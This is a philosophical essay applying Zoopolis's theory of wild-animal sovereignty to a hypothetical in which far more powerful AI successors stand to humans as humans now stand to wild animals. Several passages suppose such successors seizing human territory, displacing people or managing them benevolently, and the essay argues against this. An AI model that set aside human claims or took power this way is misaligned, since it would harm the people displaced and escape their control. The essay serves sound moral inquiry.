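# Wild-animal sovereignty in Zoopolis, applied to humans under more powerful AI successors

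## What is Zoopolis, and why put humans in the animals' place?

*Zoopolis: A Political Theory of Animal Rights* (2011), by Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, is about what human societies owe to animals. Most earlier writers on the subject approached it through ethics, asking what a being with certain capacities may claim from anyone. Donaldson and Kymlicka instead take the concepts that political theorists use for states and their members, such as citizenship, residence and sovereignty, and ask which of them suits which animals. Kymlicka teaches political philosophy at Queen's University in Canada and is best known for his work on citizenship in multicultural societies. Donaldson is a writer. In the Spanish edition, *Zoópolis, una revolución animalista* (2018), Donaldson and Kymlicka credit the word "zoopolis" to Jennifer Wolch, who coined it for an environmental ethic of cities that includes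 both humans and animals.

In its chapter on wild animals, *Zoopolis* argues that wild animal communities have a right to sovereignty, meaning a right to their territory and to their own way of life there, free of conquest, settlement and rule by outsiders, in this case humans. If the weaker party in that relation has such a right, humans might one day have reason to claim it against far more powerful artificial agents.

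### The problem the book was meant to solve

In *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka start from the political failure of animal advocacy. Organised advocacy goes back to 1824, when British campaigners founded the first Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, mainly to protect carriage horses. In the two decades before the book, American voters passed 28 of 41 referendums on animal welfare, and 63% of California voters in 2008 backed a ban on the tightest cages for pigs, calves and hens. But Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that the human population had doubled since the 1960s while wild animal populations had fallen by a third, and that humans were killing 56 billion animals a year for food, not counting aquatic animals.

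They put part of the blame on the terms of the debate, in which they find three frameworks. Welfarists hold that animal suffering matters but human interests come first, so people may use animals if they do it humanely. Ecological thinkers care about the health of ecosystems and accept culling healthy animals if the ecosystem benefits. Rights theorists hold that each animal has inviolable rights, which no benefit to others can override. Donaldson and Kymlicka side fully with the rights theorists. *Political Animals?* (Grandjean, 2014), a mostly critical review, gives the example that, on this view, nobody may kill a baboon for its organs, even to save five humans.

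This view had won over few people beyond some academics and a small circle of activists. Donaldson and Kymlicka admit that custom and self-interest explain much of the resistance, but they also fault the theory. It amounted to a short list of negative rights, meaning rights not to be owned, killed, confined, tortured or taken from one's family. Because these rights followed from the capacity for conscious experience alone, they were the same for every animal with that capacity, whatever its dealings with people. The list contained little about habitat or how humans should lay out their roads and buildings.

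The older programme's practical recommendations were rather limited. Bailey's (2013) review, also titled *Zoopolis*, summarises them as caring for the domesticated animals that already exist, breeding no more, and leaving wild animals alone. But wild animals can hardly be left alone when humans directly influence 83% of the planet, according to a Wildlife Conservation Society estimate that Bailey cites. For example, a marsh bird that nobody has hunted, caged or owned can still starve after an upstream town diverts the water.

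In *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, an interview with the Swiss organisation GBS Schweiz, Kymlicka grants that the wish to leave animals in peace is understandable after what humans have done to them. But he finds leaving them alone implausible as a general theory, because it would remove every duty to aid animals. He thinks it is speciesist (i.e. merely biased towards one's own species) to reject those duties while accepting duties to aid humans.

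### Basic rights and membership rights

Zoopolis keeps basic rights for every sentient animal and adds a second layer of rights that depend on an animal's relation to human society. States already treat people in a similar way. A state may not torture either a tourist or a citizen, but the citizen can also settle there permanently, vote and use public services. Few people think this insults the tourist, who has a country of their own.

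In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, a reply to two critics, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) insist that both layers are matters of justice. In their view, humans owe it to wild animals, as a matter of right and not charity, to respect their borders, keep pollution and other harms from spilling over, and compensate them for harm. One of the critics, Alasdair Cochrane, defends a cosmopolitan alternative in which a being's capacities largely determine what others owe it, wherever it lives and whatever community it belongs to. Cochrane would weigh a wild animal's interest in its habitat against the interests of people who want to move in. For Donaldson and Kymlicka, membership rights can include a claim to territory that keeps those people out without any such weighing.

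They sort animals into three groups, each with its own political status:

- Domesticated animals, such as dogs, are citizens. Humans bred them over many generations to live and work in human company, and so made them members of a shared society. A dog is therefore owed what membership brings, including a place in the public health scheme.
- Liminal animals live among people without being domesticated, and they are denizens, i.e. residents who are not full members. Kymlicka's example is the sparrow in his back yard. If she were a fellow citizen, he would have to protect her from hawks and owls, which would mean some kind of cage. She is better off with a secure right to stay and no one trying to kill her.
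- Wild animals belong to separate communities, and these are sovereign. The Spanish hogfish of the Belize barrier reef has no use for a right to roam the globe; its life depends on that reef, and it needs outsiders to keep from taking or ruining it. That need is the root of the argument for sovereignty.

Zoopolis assigns animals a status based on how they live in relation to people, not on their intelligence. A crow is a denizen and a sheep is a citizen, though few people would call the sheep more intelligent. The sovereign hogfish does not rank above or below the dog, and citizens, denizens and sovereigns all have the same basic rights.

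The borders between the groups are not always clear. Grandjean asks whether ants are wild or liminal, and mentions a moose that falls into a swimming pool. He argues that if different categories carry different duties, fragile categories are a serious problem. The moose seems an easy case, since one accident does not change how an animal lives, but the ants are harder to classify.

*Political Animals*, the essay in which Donaldson and Kymlicka introduce their 2025 book *Animals and the Right to Politics*, later gives at least a clearer basis for deciding doubtful cases. It places animals along two axes, how far they share a society with humans and how far they share a territory. Domesticated animals share both, liminal animals share only the territory, and wild animals share little of either. A doubtful case is then a matter of degree on one axis or the other. The political theorist Rainer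 Bauböck, replying in the same forum, finds the threefold division very helpful, though he doubts that the animals in it can be the political equals of humans.

### The reversed case

AI successors are AI systems that act on their own account and have taken over from humans as the most powerful agents. The reversed case is a hypothetical in which these successors hold roughly the same position over humans that humans now hold over wild animals.

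The first of the supposition's two parts is a large gap in both power and intelligence. The successors could settle, mine or build over any place where people live, and people could neither stop them nor follow much of their reasoning. Power and intelligence have to be named separately because one group can overpower another without being more intelligent, as European colonists overpowered the indigenous peoples of the Americas. A theory that dealt only with power would also leave out the argument, common in the case of animals, that the more intelligent party is entitled to more.

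The second part is that the successors can act on moral reasons. They can understand that a plan would wreck the lives of the people in its way, and can drop the plan for that reason. If they could not answer for what they do, they would have no duties to anyone, just as a falcon does not wrong the songbird it kills. Grandjean's case against animal citizenship centres on this accountability, which he argues animals lack. The successors could have the capacity and still use it badly, as humans do when they kill 56 billion animals a year.

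The supposition leaves open whether the successors are conscious, and whether they seized power or people handed it to them. In Zoopolis, a being's basic rights depend on its own sentience, so humans would have these rights whether or not their successors are conscious.

All this is a supposition and not a description of present AI.

Donaldson and Kymlicka wrote about humans and animals, and a short search found no published work applying their theory to AI successors. Claims about humans in the animals' place are therefore inferences from the theory, unless they are attributed to a named author.

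The argument starts from animals because the human version of sovereignty assumes more equality than humans would have with more powerful AI successors. Donaldson and Kymlicka borrowed the idea from relations between human peoples. In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, Bauböck points out that states are sovereign in two senses. Each has a right to be free of interference, and each is an equal author of the international law that binds them all. He accepts that the right against interference can extend to communities of wild animals, but he does not think that joint authorship can. Treaties that protect their habitats would still be made among human states and monitored by human institutions.

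This leaves the weaker party with a kind of sovereignty whose rules it did not help write and cannot enforce. If the gap between AI successors and humans were as wide as supposed, humans might well have to rely on this kind of sovereignty. It would be more useful to humans if they and their successors could still make law together. How far they could do so is one of the points on which the comparison with wild animals may fail.

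### Three uses of the comparison

People can put humans in the animals' place for different purposes, and an argument that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

One reason to put humans in the animals' place is to test whether our principles are consistent. Suppose somebody thinks that humans may drain a wetland and build on it because humans are the more intelligent species and have better uses for the land. In the reversed case, the successors are more intelligent than humans and may have better uses for Ohio. The person can accept that the successors may take Ohio, give up the principle, or find a morally relevant difference between Ohioans and marsh birds beyond the bare fact of being human. The test does not settle which of these to choose, but it does rule out applying the principle to birds and not to humans without identifying such a difference.

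Donaldson and Kymlicka know that readers may take offence when they compare the treatment of animals to slavery or colonisation. They answer that such a comparison should be judged by whether it sheds light on particular aspects of injustice that are otherwise hard to see. They were applying lessons from human history to animals, but the standard works just as well when humans are put in the animals' place. It implies that the comparison has to be justified point by point, since it may be illuminating about territory and misleading about, say, consent.

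Another purpose is to work out what AI successors would owe to humans if they were our much stronger neighbours. This requires assuming, at least for the sake of argument, that the theory in Zoopolis is sound. The answers hold only if the theory is right about wild animals and humans resemble wild animals in the respects it relies on. Someone who rejects sovereignty for wild animals can still use the reversed case to test their own principles, but should not expect it to establish what successors must do.

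The comparison is useful for questions of consistency and duty, but it is poorly suited to the third purpose, prediction. Humans' bad treatment of animals is poor evidence that more powerful AI systems would treat humans badly, because the systems' conduct would depend on what they wanted and how they came to be built. Even if they owed humans a territory, they might not leave humans one. Donaldson and Kymlicka face the same gap between duty and conduct in the human case. In *Political Animals*, they acknowledge that some readers cannot imagine humans ever giving up their claims over animals, a doubt they take seriously but do not share.

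## Why would a community of wild animals have a right to sovereignty?

In the reply to their critics, Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that humans ought to give up their claims over wild animals. Their argument starts from what rights are for. A right protects an important interest against a standard threat, meaning one common enough that people can expect it. The right to a fair trial, for instance, protects people's interest in freedom against careless or vindictive officials. In the interview with GBS Schweiz, Kymlicka similarly says that anyone defining a right should begin with the injustice it would block.

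Applied to sovereignty, the argument has five steps:

1. Sovereignty protects an interest in keeping up a way of life that depends on a particular territory. The standard threats to this interest are conquest, colonisation, displacement and rule by outsiders.
2. Wild animals have this interest.
3. Humans expose them to these threats.
4. Sovereignty would protect the interest better than milder safeguards do.
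5. Humans therefore owe wild animals sovereignty, and should assign it to whichever group lets it serve this purpose.

Donaldson and Kymlicka suggest that wild animals have a stronger interest in their territory than humans do, since they often depend on a narrower ecological niche. A critic might doubt that they have any interest in a particular place because, as Cochrane (2013) observes in *Cosmozoopolis*, they neither know about borders nor respect them. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that animals do move about, but in patterns that people can map. Wildebeest follow the same routes through the wet and dry seasons. Flying squirrels nest together for warmth, so they need a habitat large enough to feed a whole nest. Governments already plan conservation around such patterns.

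The threats are easier to show. Kymlicka says that humans often treat wild land as *terra nullius*, land that belongs to nobody, and occupy or pollute it without justifying it. The animals they drive out then crowd onto land where others already live, which spreads the conflict. He sees the same pattern in the European colonisation of indigenous peoples and thinks sovereignty is the right remedy for both.

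Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that wild animals need sovereignty and not something milder, such as the weighing of interests that Cochrane favours. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Avery Kolers between terrestrial cosmopolitanism, which holds that everyone has an equal claim to the whole earth, and a right to place, which is a right to keep living in a particular territory. European colonists in the Americas often appealed to terrestrial cosmopolitanism. It gave some weight to the interests of the people already living there, but larger or stronger groups could easily outweigh them. Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that wild animals need a right that rules out taking their territory, however the competing interests compare. The history supports them, though it mainly shows that weighing goes badly when the stronger party does it. An impartial court might have weighed the interests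 better, but wild animals have never had access to one.

### Why the holder is a reef and not a species

Donaldson and Kymlicka identify the holder of the right last, and they think people do much the same with human sovereignty. In many cases, people construct a state to exercise sovereignty rather than recognising an existing state as sovereign.

The Belize barrier reef shows how the purpose of sovereignty determines who should hold it. If a legislature tried to protect the Spanish hogfish by making that species sovereign over the reef, it would have to explain why the other species there get nothing, although they depend on the same water. Outsiders could also take the smaller animals that hogfish eat, leaving the hogfish to starve in their own territory. Giving every species exclusive control of the whole reef would create many rival sovereigns over one place. A separate right for each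 fish would not help much either, because each fish needs a working reef, which nobody can secure for one fish alone. Sovereignty over the entire Caribbean would include waters that have little to do with life on the reef.

The reef is the smallest unit that covers what its animals need. For this reason, Donaldson and Kymlicka assign sovereignty to multi-species habitats or ecological regions. They base the boundaries on ecological features, such as a watershed, a mountain range, an island, or a band of similar temperature and rainfall. Animals that migrate long distances need a more flexible arrangement, so Kymlicka proposes mobility corridors and overlapping forms of sovereignty, for which he finds precedents among human states.

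The interests at stake belong to the individual animals, and the habitat is where those interests overlap, so the reef has no moral status of its own. Donaldson and Kymlicka reject the view that habitats have rights. That view would bring them close to the ecological thinkers who accept culling healthy animals for the good of an ecosystem. In the interview, Kymlicka is happy to say either that each species has a sovereignty right and pools it with the others, or that the right belongs to all the species together.

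### Can predators and prey form a community?

Cochrane and Horta (in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, 2013) both object that the animals of one habitat do not form a community that could hold a right to sovereignty. According to Cochrane, humans form political communities to pursue shared enterprises and maintain feelings of affiliation. He finds little sign of either among the cheetahs, hyenas, gazelles, vultures and locusts of the African savannah, where one animal's success often means another's death. A group can claim to run its own affairs only if its members have affairs in common, and he can't see what those would be on a savannah.

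Horta requires a community to have cohesion, common aims, some mutual support and somebody who makes decisions. He grants that some social animals meet this standard, because their leaders decide where to migrate and whether to fight or flee. But many animals live in groups that make no collective decisions, and most relations between species benefit only one side or harm at least one. Ecologists call living things that interact a "biotic community", but in Horta's view such interaction doesn't make them a community in his sense, since armies at war also interact.

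Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that both critics ask their questions in the wrong order. Sovereignty is a tool for protecting interests and "is not a prize" for groups that cooperate enough. To defeat the argument, the critics would have to show that wild animals have no deep interest in their territory, or that sovereignty would not protect it, and Donaldson and Kymlicka find neither point in their papers. They add that human states often fall short of the critics' standard. A hermit is still a citizen, and some states contain ethnic or religious groups that do little more than tolerate one another, though all may need the same land. Animals in one habitat also depend on each other materially. Vultures and hyenas clear away carcasses that would spread disease, and elephants and crocodiles open up vegetation so other animals can move and feed.

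The reply works well as an argument against invasion. Two peoples at war may share no aims, but if both live in the valley they are fighting over, both lose when a third power floods it. Nor does a civil war entitle a neighbouring state to annex the country. Similarly, even if a gazelle would be better off without cheetahs, it would be worse off if a mine replaced the grassland. This partly answers another of Cochrane's objections, that starving, diseased or hunted animals can hardly have an interest in preserving their community in its current form. These animals could benefit from changes to the grassland and still have an interest in keeping the mine out.

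This argument for sovereignty works less well against an outsider who comes to help. If sovereignty is a tool, there may be a better one, and in *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis*, Cormier and Rossi consider whether there is one for prey. A persecuted human minority could secede and form its own state. Gazelles cannot secede, but humans could in principle do something similar for them by keeping predators in separate sanctuaries and feeding them artificial meat. Donaldson and Kymlicka object that ending predation would mean confining animals in compartments and managing them permanently. Cormier and Rossi reply that species which do not eat one another could share a sanctuary, and that the managers could stay almost invisible. They do not recommend trying it, since nobody now knows how to do it without risking greater harm. Still, they have found a gap in the argument, because if the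 only purpose of sovereignty were to keep animals safe, a sufficiently capable outsider might keep them safer.

Hooley (2022), in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, objects instead that the sovereignty model stretches the concept "beyond recognition" and obscures the duty of human states to stop their own citizens from harming wild animals. He would place the animals in protectorates, modeled on existing protected human states. The two proposals may differ less than their names suggest, because Donaldson and Kymlicka already count protectorates among the complex forms that sovereignty can take. The word still matters in one respect, because a parliament can vote to abolish a nature reserve it created but has no authority over sovereign land.

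### Safety from outsiders and authorship of one's life

In a footnote to their reply, Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish two interests that sovereignty serves. The first is protection from outsiders who would destroy, settle or exploit the habitat. The second is self-determination, or directing one's own life, which includes taking risks and making choices without being managed by others.

The protective ground covers any sentient animal that could lose its habitat. Donaldson and Kymlicka agree with Horta that the self-determination ground is more plausible for social, K-selected species such as elephants, which have few young and give each a lot of care, than for r-selected species such as cod, which have enormous numbers of young and give them little or no care.

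The distinction matters when the outsider means well. In *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka compare interference with animal communities to the Nazi invasion of Poland. Horta objects that the Nazis invaded for their own benefit and at the Poles' expense, which explains the wrong without appealing to sovereignty. An animal community needs only the protective ground against an invader like that. But the protective ground gives little reason to keep out a benevolent administrator who could feed everyone and end predation, since many of the animals would be safer under the administrator. That reason has to come from self-determination.

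Horta doubts that animals have such a reason. He infers from Donaldson and Kymlicka's own view, that domesticated animals can live well while depending on people, that running one's own life is valuable only for what it brings. He thinks it loses that value when only intervention can save most individuals from suffering and death. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that dependence is not demeaning in itself. They think it is wrong to treat individuals as dependent where they can manage for themselves, or to make them dependent in the first place.

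As evidence that wild animals object to being managed, Donaldson and Kymlicka cite the historian Jason Hribal, who has documented animals in zoos, circuses and laboratories that keep trying to escape, attack people or stop working even after long captivity. *Zoopolis* similarly argues that wild animals show they want sovereignty by avoiding humans. *Humanitarian Intervention in Nature* (Mannino, 2015) answers that animals do not understand their situation well enough to compare it with the alternatives. That seems right as far as it goes, because an animal's escape from a cage is good evidence that it dislikes the cage but rather poor evidence of how it would feel about a well-run sanctuary it has never seen.

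### Species that lose nearly all their young

Mannino quotes estimates that a lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a trout 20,000 fry and an oyster perhaps a hundred million young. If a population stays about the same size, only one offspring per parent survives on average. Most of the others die very young, and Horta stresses that the great majority of animals belong to species that reproduce this way.

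Donaldson and Kymlicka base part of their case for wild-animal sovereignty on competence, a community's ability to meet the challenges of its way of life without outside management. In a brief discussion in the chapter on wild animals in Zoopolis, they admit that the competence argument is stronger for mammals with few young than for the many amphibians and reptiles that lay vast numbers of eggs and leave them. They would still respect the sovereignty of both, because they think two other considerations make up the difference: humans know too little to intervene safely, and animals flourish in ways of life that intervention would disrupt.

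In the interview with GBS Schweiz, Kymlicka concedes further that a community that cannot care for most of its members is a kind of chronically failed state, and that for species with huge numbers of offspring "our principled argument for rights of sovereignty is weak". The remaining argument for sovereignty is mostly practical. If somebody altered frogs so that they no longer had hundreds of tadpoles, the fish, birds and mammals that eat tadpoles would need other food, and whoever supplied it would soon be managing those animals too.

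The concession weakens the protective ground less. Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish between saying that an animal would have been better off never being born and saying that it would be better off dead. A bulldozer or a chemical spill still harms a living frog, however poor its chances of survival were when it hatched. But for a hatchling with only minutes to live, the harm that sovereignty prevents looks small. Some writers on wild animal suffering conclude that humans should reduce wild habitat. Mannino adds that sovereignty is not a safe default where there is minimal evidence of competence, since it might oblige humans to stand by during a catastrophe.

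In the wild, r-selected and K-selected species live side by side, and a frog's pond may lie in a territory that otters also need. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that many r-selected animals have little chance of a flourishing life, but argue that rescuing them would undermine the autonomy of the countless animals that can live well in the wild. On this argument, the frog's place in a sovereign territory depends a good deal on the otter's claim. Horta concludes instead that humans should not withhold help from r-selected animals for the sake of K-selected ones. His position is hard to dismiss for anyone who counts individuals equally, because r-selected animals are far more numerous.

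### Which ground carries over to humans?

If AI successors were in the humans' position, the concession about species with many young would not apply to humans, who have few children, care for them for many years and usually see them grow up. This is an inference from Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory.

The protective ground carries over to humans, though with a weaker link to any particular place. A hogfish cannot leave its reef for the prairie, but most people from Ohio could live in Oregon. Humans' ties to a territory are largely social, such as their language, law, work, and the people they know. These ties are strong. Donaldson and Kymlicka count the denial of territorial rights among the gravest injustices in history, though its victims were physically able to live elsewhere. But human adaptability leaves more room for bargaining. AI successors that wanted the site of a town could offer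 to move the whole town, including its institutions, and the residents might accept. They could make no comparable offer to a reef. If the successors wanted most of the habitable earth, however, adaptability would help little.

The argument from self-determination applies more strongly to humans than to almost any wild animal, and Donaldson and Kymlicka make it with a human example. Murder and other violent crime are nearly a hundred times as common in parts of Latin America and Africa as in parts of East Asia, yet the rest of the world would not let Japan declare Honduras a failed state and turn it into a protectorate to improve public safety. One reason is that powerful states could abuse such interventions by passing off greed as rescue. The other is that Hondurans have an interest in leading their own lives, which includes the "freedom to make mistakes". This second reason holds even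 if Japan would govern well, so it would also count against rule by AI successors that could govern humans well.

Humans can also compare an offer of management with the life they have and then accept or refuse it, which Mannino says animals cannot do. An informed refusal is much better evidence than an escape from a zoo. It would be weaker evidence, though, if the successors were so much more intelligent that people could not understand what they were refusing.

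Human groups have a further claim to sovereignty that animal communities lack. Milburn (2016), in *Nonhuman animals and sovereignty*, draws on the philosopher Bernd Ladwig to argue that sovereignty for human groups rests partly on respect for their capacity for moral learning. A state that treats women or gay people unjustly can recognize the injustice and change its laws. Milburn uses this difference against Donaldson and Kymlicka, because it lets a critic call animal communities failed states without calling human ones failed too. It also gives more powerful AI successors one more reason to let humans govern themselves.

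Under the method used for the reef, human states might have to pool their sovereignty and hold the right jointly, as Kymlicka imagines species doing. Human borders mostly divide human states from one another, and a single state might be too small to protect anyone against successors that could foul an ocean or occupy a continent. People would not need to be on good terms with one another to share sovereignty.

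Cochrane's and Horta's doubts about community hardly apply to humans, who plainly have shared enterprises and leaders who make decisions. A human claim to sovereignty could therefore succeed even if Donaldson and Kymlicka were wrong about wild animals. Their reply to those doubts would become important if AI successors set a higher standard. A far more intelligent AI might see no real collective decision in a parliament, just as Horta sees none in a shoal of fish. Humans could then lose their sovereignty if it depended on political achievement. On Donaldson and Kymlicka's account they would keep it, because they would still have a territory and a way of life to lose.

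## Would superior intelligence entitle AI successors to set human claims aside?

The argument for sovereignty assumes that the stronger party has to take the weaker party's interests seriously. Someone could grant that humans have territories and ways of life to lose and still think that a far more intelligent being may take both, much as most people think a farmer may plough up a field full of voles. In the second chapter of *Zoopolis*, Donaldson and Kymlicka answer this objection as it applies to animals, arguing that basic rights do not depend on intelligence.

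### Selfhood and personhood

Selfhood, in that chapter, means having a subjective life that can go well or badly for the one living it. Personhood requires more sophisticated abilities, such as language, abstract reasoning, long-term planning and making moral agreements. Kant and many later philosophers reserved the strongest rights for persons. Donaldson and Kymlicka extend them to every self, and so to every sentient animal. They call these rights inviolable, though Reus (2015), in *Quels droits politiques pour les animaux ?*, a French introduction to the book, notes that they allow exceptions.

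One reason for choosing selfhood is that what happens to sentient beings "matters because it matters to them", a phrase Bailey quotes from the book. The pain of a broken wing is bad for a hen even if she can't describe it and has no plans for next year.

The other reason comes from the human case. Donaldson and Kymlicka call the capacity for reasoned moral agency a fragile achievement that people have to varying degrees at different points in their lives. A newborn does not have it yet, and someone with advanced dementia has lost it. If human rights depended on personhood, people would lack protection when they were least able to protect themselves. Bailey points out that the United Nations did not declare intellectually disabled people the moral equals of everyone else until 1971.

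Many people feel that a human life is worth more than a hen's, and Donaldson and Kymlicka don't need to deny this. The death of a young person may be more tragic than the death of an old one, but a hospital may not kill the old to provide organs for the young. By inference from Donaldson and Kymlicka's view, the same limit would apply to AI successors. Even if successors lived longer and richer lives than humans, so that the loss of one was the greater tragedy, they would have no right to sacrifice a human to prevent it.

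Successors could also have personhood without selfhood, which no animal does. Suppose they reasoned, spoke and planned far better than any human but had no experiences at all. They would pass every test of personhood without being selves, while a newborn baby is a self but would fail every test. *Zoopolis* bases rights on selfhood, so the baby would have rights and the successors would have only duties. If rights were based on personhood instead, the successors would have them and the baby would not.

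### The argument from superior beings

Animal advocates often ask people how they would like it if a stronger and cleverer species landed on earth and began to farm them. Southan (2015), in *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights*, calls this the alien invasion argument and traces it to the Golden Rule. With AI successors in place of the aliens, it is a stricter version of the consistency test about the wetland and Ohio:

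1. Humans may set aside animals' most basic claims because humans are far more intelligent.
2. If greater intelligence is a good enough reason for humans, it is a good enough reason for any being that is equally far above another.
3. AI successors would be as far above humans as humans are above animals.
4. AI successors may therefore set aside humans' most basic claims.
5. But they may not.
6. So it is false that humans may set aside animals' most basic claims because they are far more intelligent.

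If superior intelligence entitles humans to set animals' claims aside, it also entitles more intelligent AI successors to set human claims aside. Anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion has to reject a premise. Pointing to the size of the intelligence gap doesn't avoid it, because the reversed case includes that gap. Reserving the entitlement for humans would mean relying on the bare fact of being human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* gives the usual objection, that belonging to a species is a matter of luck, no more morally interesting than being born in Malaysia or Canada.

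The premise that successors may not set human claims aside is the one most open to doubt, because only humans find it obvious. Successors who believed that the more intelligent may use the less intelligent could consistently accept that they were entitled to take human territory such as Ohio. An argument that relies on this premise can therefore persuade people who are already sure of their own rights, but it would not persuade the successors. Persuading them would require the positive case for selfhood, which begins from the fact that a human life matters to the human living it. Successors could accept this fact without thinking humans clever.

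Even some defenders of animal experiments do not think superior intelligence is enough to justify experimenting on others. In *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), Speaking of Research, a group that supports animal experiments, imagines extraterrestrials who find human mathematics and physics childish and debate whether to experiment on people. The group holds that the Gorgons' superior intellect is not enough information to answer the question, and first asks whether they have a moral society. If they resembled the Borg of *Star Trek*, who absorb every civilisation they meet, a moral answer would make no difference to what they did. The AI successors considered here can act on moral reasons, so the answer could affect how they treat humans.

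Rank has nonetheless played a large part in human rights theory. *Rethinking Human Rights for a More-Than-Human World* (Kymlicka, 2024), which updates Kymlicka's 2018 article *Human Rights without Human Supremacism*, traces this to the philosopher Jacques Maritain, one of the theorists behind the Universal Declaration of 1948. Maritain thought human rights should mark a radical distinction between persons and all other beings. Kymlicka finds the idea again in recent work on human dignity. Jeremy Waldron describes dignity as a high rank that once belonged to aristocrats and now belongs to everyone, and he illustrates it by contrast with cattle and horses. George Kateb holds that "on earth, humanity is the greatest type of being".

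Kymlicka objects to this on behalf of animals and of vulnerable human groups. The case of AI successors suggests a further objection, which he does not make. On the obvious reading, Kateb's premise would become false once AI successors surpassed humans, and a right that depended on it would lapse just when people needed it. Waldron's view fares better, because a high rank need not be the highest. But to help, that rank would have to protect humans from those above them, and being superior to cattle does not explain why it should.

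Kymlicka favours an alternative that does not base rights on rank. In the 1980s Henry Shue and James Nickel each based human rights on people's basic interests, the standard threats to those interests, and the duty of institutions to guard against those threats. Donaldson and Kymlicka's argument for sovereignty has the same pattern. Later writers added vulnerability, care and the capabilities a person needs to flourish. Humans would keep rights with this kind of basis if a superior being arrived, and a theory that starts from vulnerability would be more relevant to them than it is now.

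Some campaigners worry that if people stop insisting on their superiority to animals, it will be easier to treat minorities as less than human. Kymlicka thinks the evidence suggests the opposite. In experiments, people who read a newspaper story about human superiority over animals expressed more prejudice against other human groups, whereas those who read that animals share valued human traits became more willing to treat such groups as equals. This support is modest, because opinions given just after reading a story are different from how people treat each other, but it does make the worry look less pressing.

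### A threshold that humans pass

The best reply to the argument from superior beings is that moral status may depend on a threshold of ability rather than on rank. Every being above the threshold would have full rights, however far above it some of them are, just as a forty-year-old gets no more votes than a nineteen-year-old because both are past the voting age. Humans would meet the threshold, hens would not, and AI successors would gain no extra rights by being further above it. This reply rejects the first premise, since humans would be permitted to use animals because the animals fall below the threshold, whatever the size of the gap between them.

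The reply is consistent, and it shows that someone can deny rights to hens without accepting that the successors may set human claims aside. But a defender must still explain where the line is and why. If rights require the ability to understand moral reasons, newborns and many people with severe dementia do not qualify. A defender can answer that rights belong to members of a kind that normally has this ability, but that brings back the appeal to species. It also seems strange that a baby should be safe from the successors only because most other humans can reason.

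The successors could also draw the line for rights at some ability that humans lack, and a human who had drawn it just below humanity would need to explain why that was the better place. Moral agency is not an arbitrary choice, because it explains why agents are answerable to each other. But it explains who has duties better than who has rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes beings who can recognise moral claims from beings who can be wronged, and a baby belongs only to the second group.

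Donaldson and Kymlicka also set a threshold for moral claims, but they set it at selfhood, lower than their opponents do. Below that threshold, there is nobody for whom things can go badly. It would be hard for anyone to raise it in good faith. To set it above humans, successors would have to say that a person's agony matters to that person but gives no one else a strong reason not to cause it.

Successors might instead accept that human interests count but argue that their own are stronger. Literary Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle?* explains the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer's view that equally strong interests count equally, whoever has them. On this view, if an elephant can suffer more intensely and for longer than an ant, the elephant has more at stake. Successors with vastly deeper experiences could take Ohio on these grounds without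 any prejudice against humans. Anyone who settles conflicts by adding up interests would have to take this argument seriously, but Donaldson and Kymlicka could reject it, at least where basic rights are concerned, because they hold those rights to be inviolable.

### What if the aliens were vegan?

Southan, a freelance writer and former vegan, calls the alien invasion argument something of a cheat because it puts humans in the animals' place but lets them keep human minds. A pig in a slaughterhouse, he says, doesn't suffer the existential anguish that a person would. That is probably right, but he grants that pigs and people both suffer and want to live, and the argument needs nothing more.

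Southan's main reply is that the argument proves too little. If the aliens followed vegan ethics and treated humans as vegans treat wild animals, they would not farm anybody. But they could still empty every shop and warehouse of fruit, grain and beans, and regard the resulting famine as an unfortunate side effect. They could demolish houses to make room for their own, evict the owners without compensation, and trap or poison anyone who came back to raid the crops. Southan points out that human agriculture does much the same to wild animals. He cites the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which in 2004 named habitat loss, driven by farming and forestry, as the most pervasive threat to birds, mammals and amphibians.

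These aliens would be unwelcome, but whether they would be doing wrong depends on what they owe to the people already living there, which a bare rule against using others hardly covers. Donaldson and Kymlicka find the same gap in older animal rights theory, and they introduced territorial rights largely to fill it. Under their theory, an alien who never ate a human but took the whole of Ohio would still have committed a grave injustice. Southan's example therefore counts against a theory that only prohibits eating, caging and experimenting, but it supports the territorial rights that *Zoopolis* adds.

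Southan himself draws a bleaker conclusion. He argues that because resources are limited, everything humans take is a loss to other animals, and that because humans cannot cooperate with wild animals, they have "little choice but to dominate". The first claim may be roughly true, but the second does not follow from it, because there are many positions between taking nothing and taking whatever one likes. Two countries that fish the same sea each leave less for the other, but this does not entitle either to annex the other's coast. If Southan were right, humans would have no principled objection to losing their land when the roles were reversed. He more or less accepts this when he says that we had better hope the aliens do not try to be like us.

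### Does the human record weaken the human claim?

Without claiming any right based on rank, the successors could point to the billions of animals humans kill for food and ask why anyone with that record should expect better treatment. The answer given here is an inference from ordinary cases between humans.

Suppose a burglar comes home to find that other burglars have emptied his house. His neighbours will not be moved by his outrage, but the other burglars have still committed theft, and the police should still return his furniture. Philosophers would say that he has lost some of his standing to complain, meaning his position to blame others for what he does himself, but that he still has a right to his property.

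A man who eats meat and believes that the strong may do as they please with the weak can't consistently object to being displaced by more powerful AI successors. But he may still have the right he appeals to, because a basic right grounded in selfhood does not depend on what its holder believes about rights. If it did, babies would have none. Someone who believes that a moral threshold separates humans from animals can object consistently, though they may be wrong about the threshold.

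A burglar may be in no position to complain when his own house is burgled, but other people could complain for him. Humans who mistreat animals may be in a similar position if AI successors set human claims aside. However, some humans have spent their lives opposing the treatment of animals, and many more have not been born yet. A fair-minded successor could also object on its own account, as a bystander might object to the second burglary.

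Humanity's treatment of animals may make human objections seem hypocritical, but the successors could not easily use it to justify setting human claims aside. If that treatment was wrong, it was wrong because it sacrificed some selves for the benefit of others, and the successors would be doing the same to humans. If it was not wrong, they have nothing to hold against humanity.

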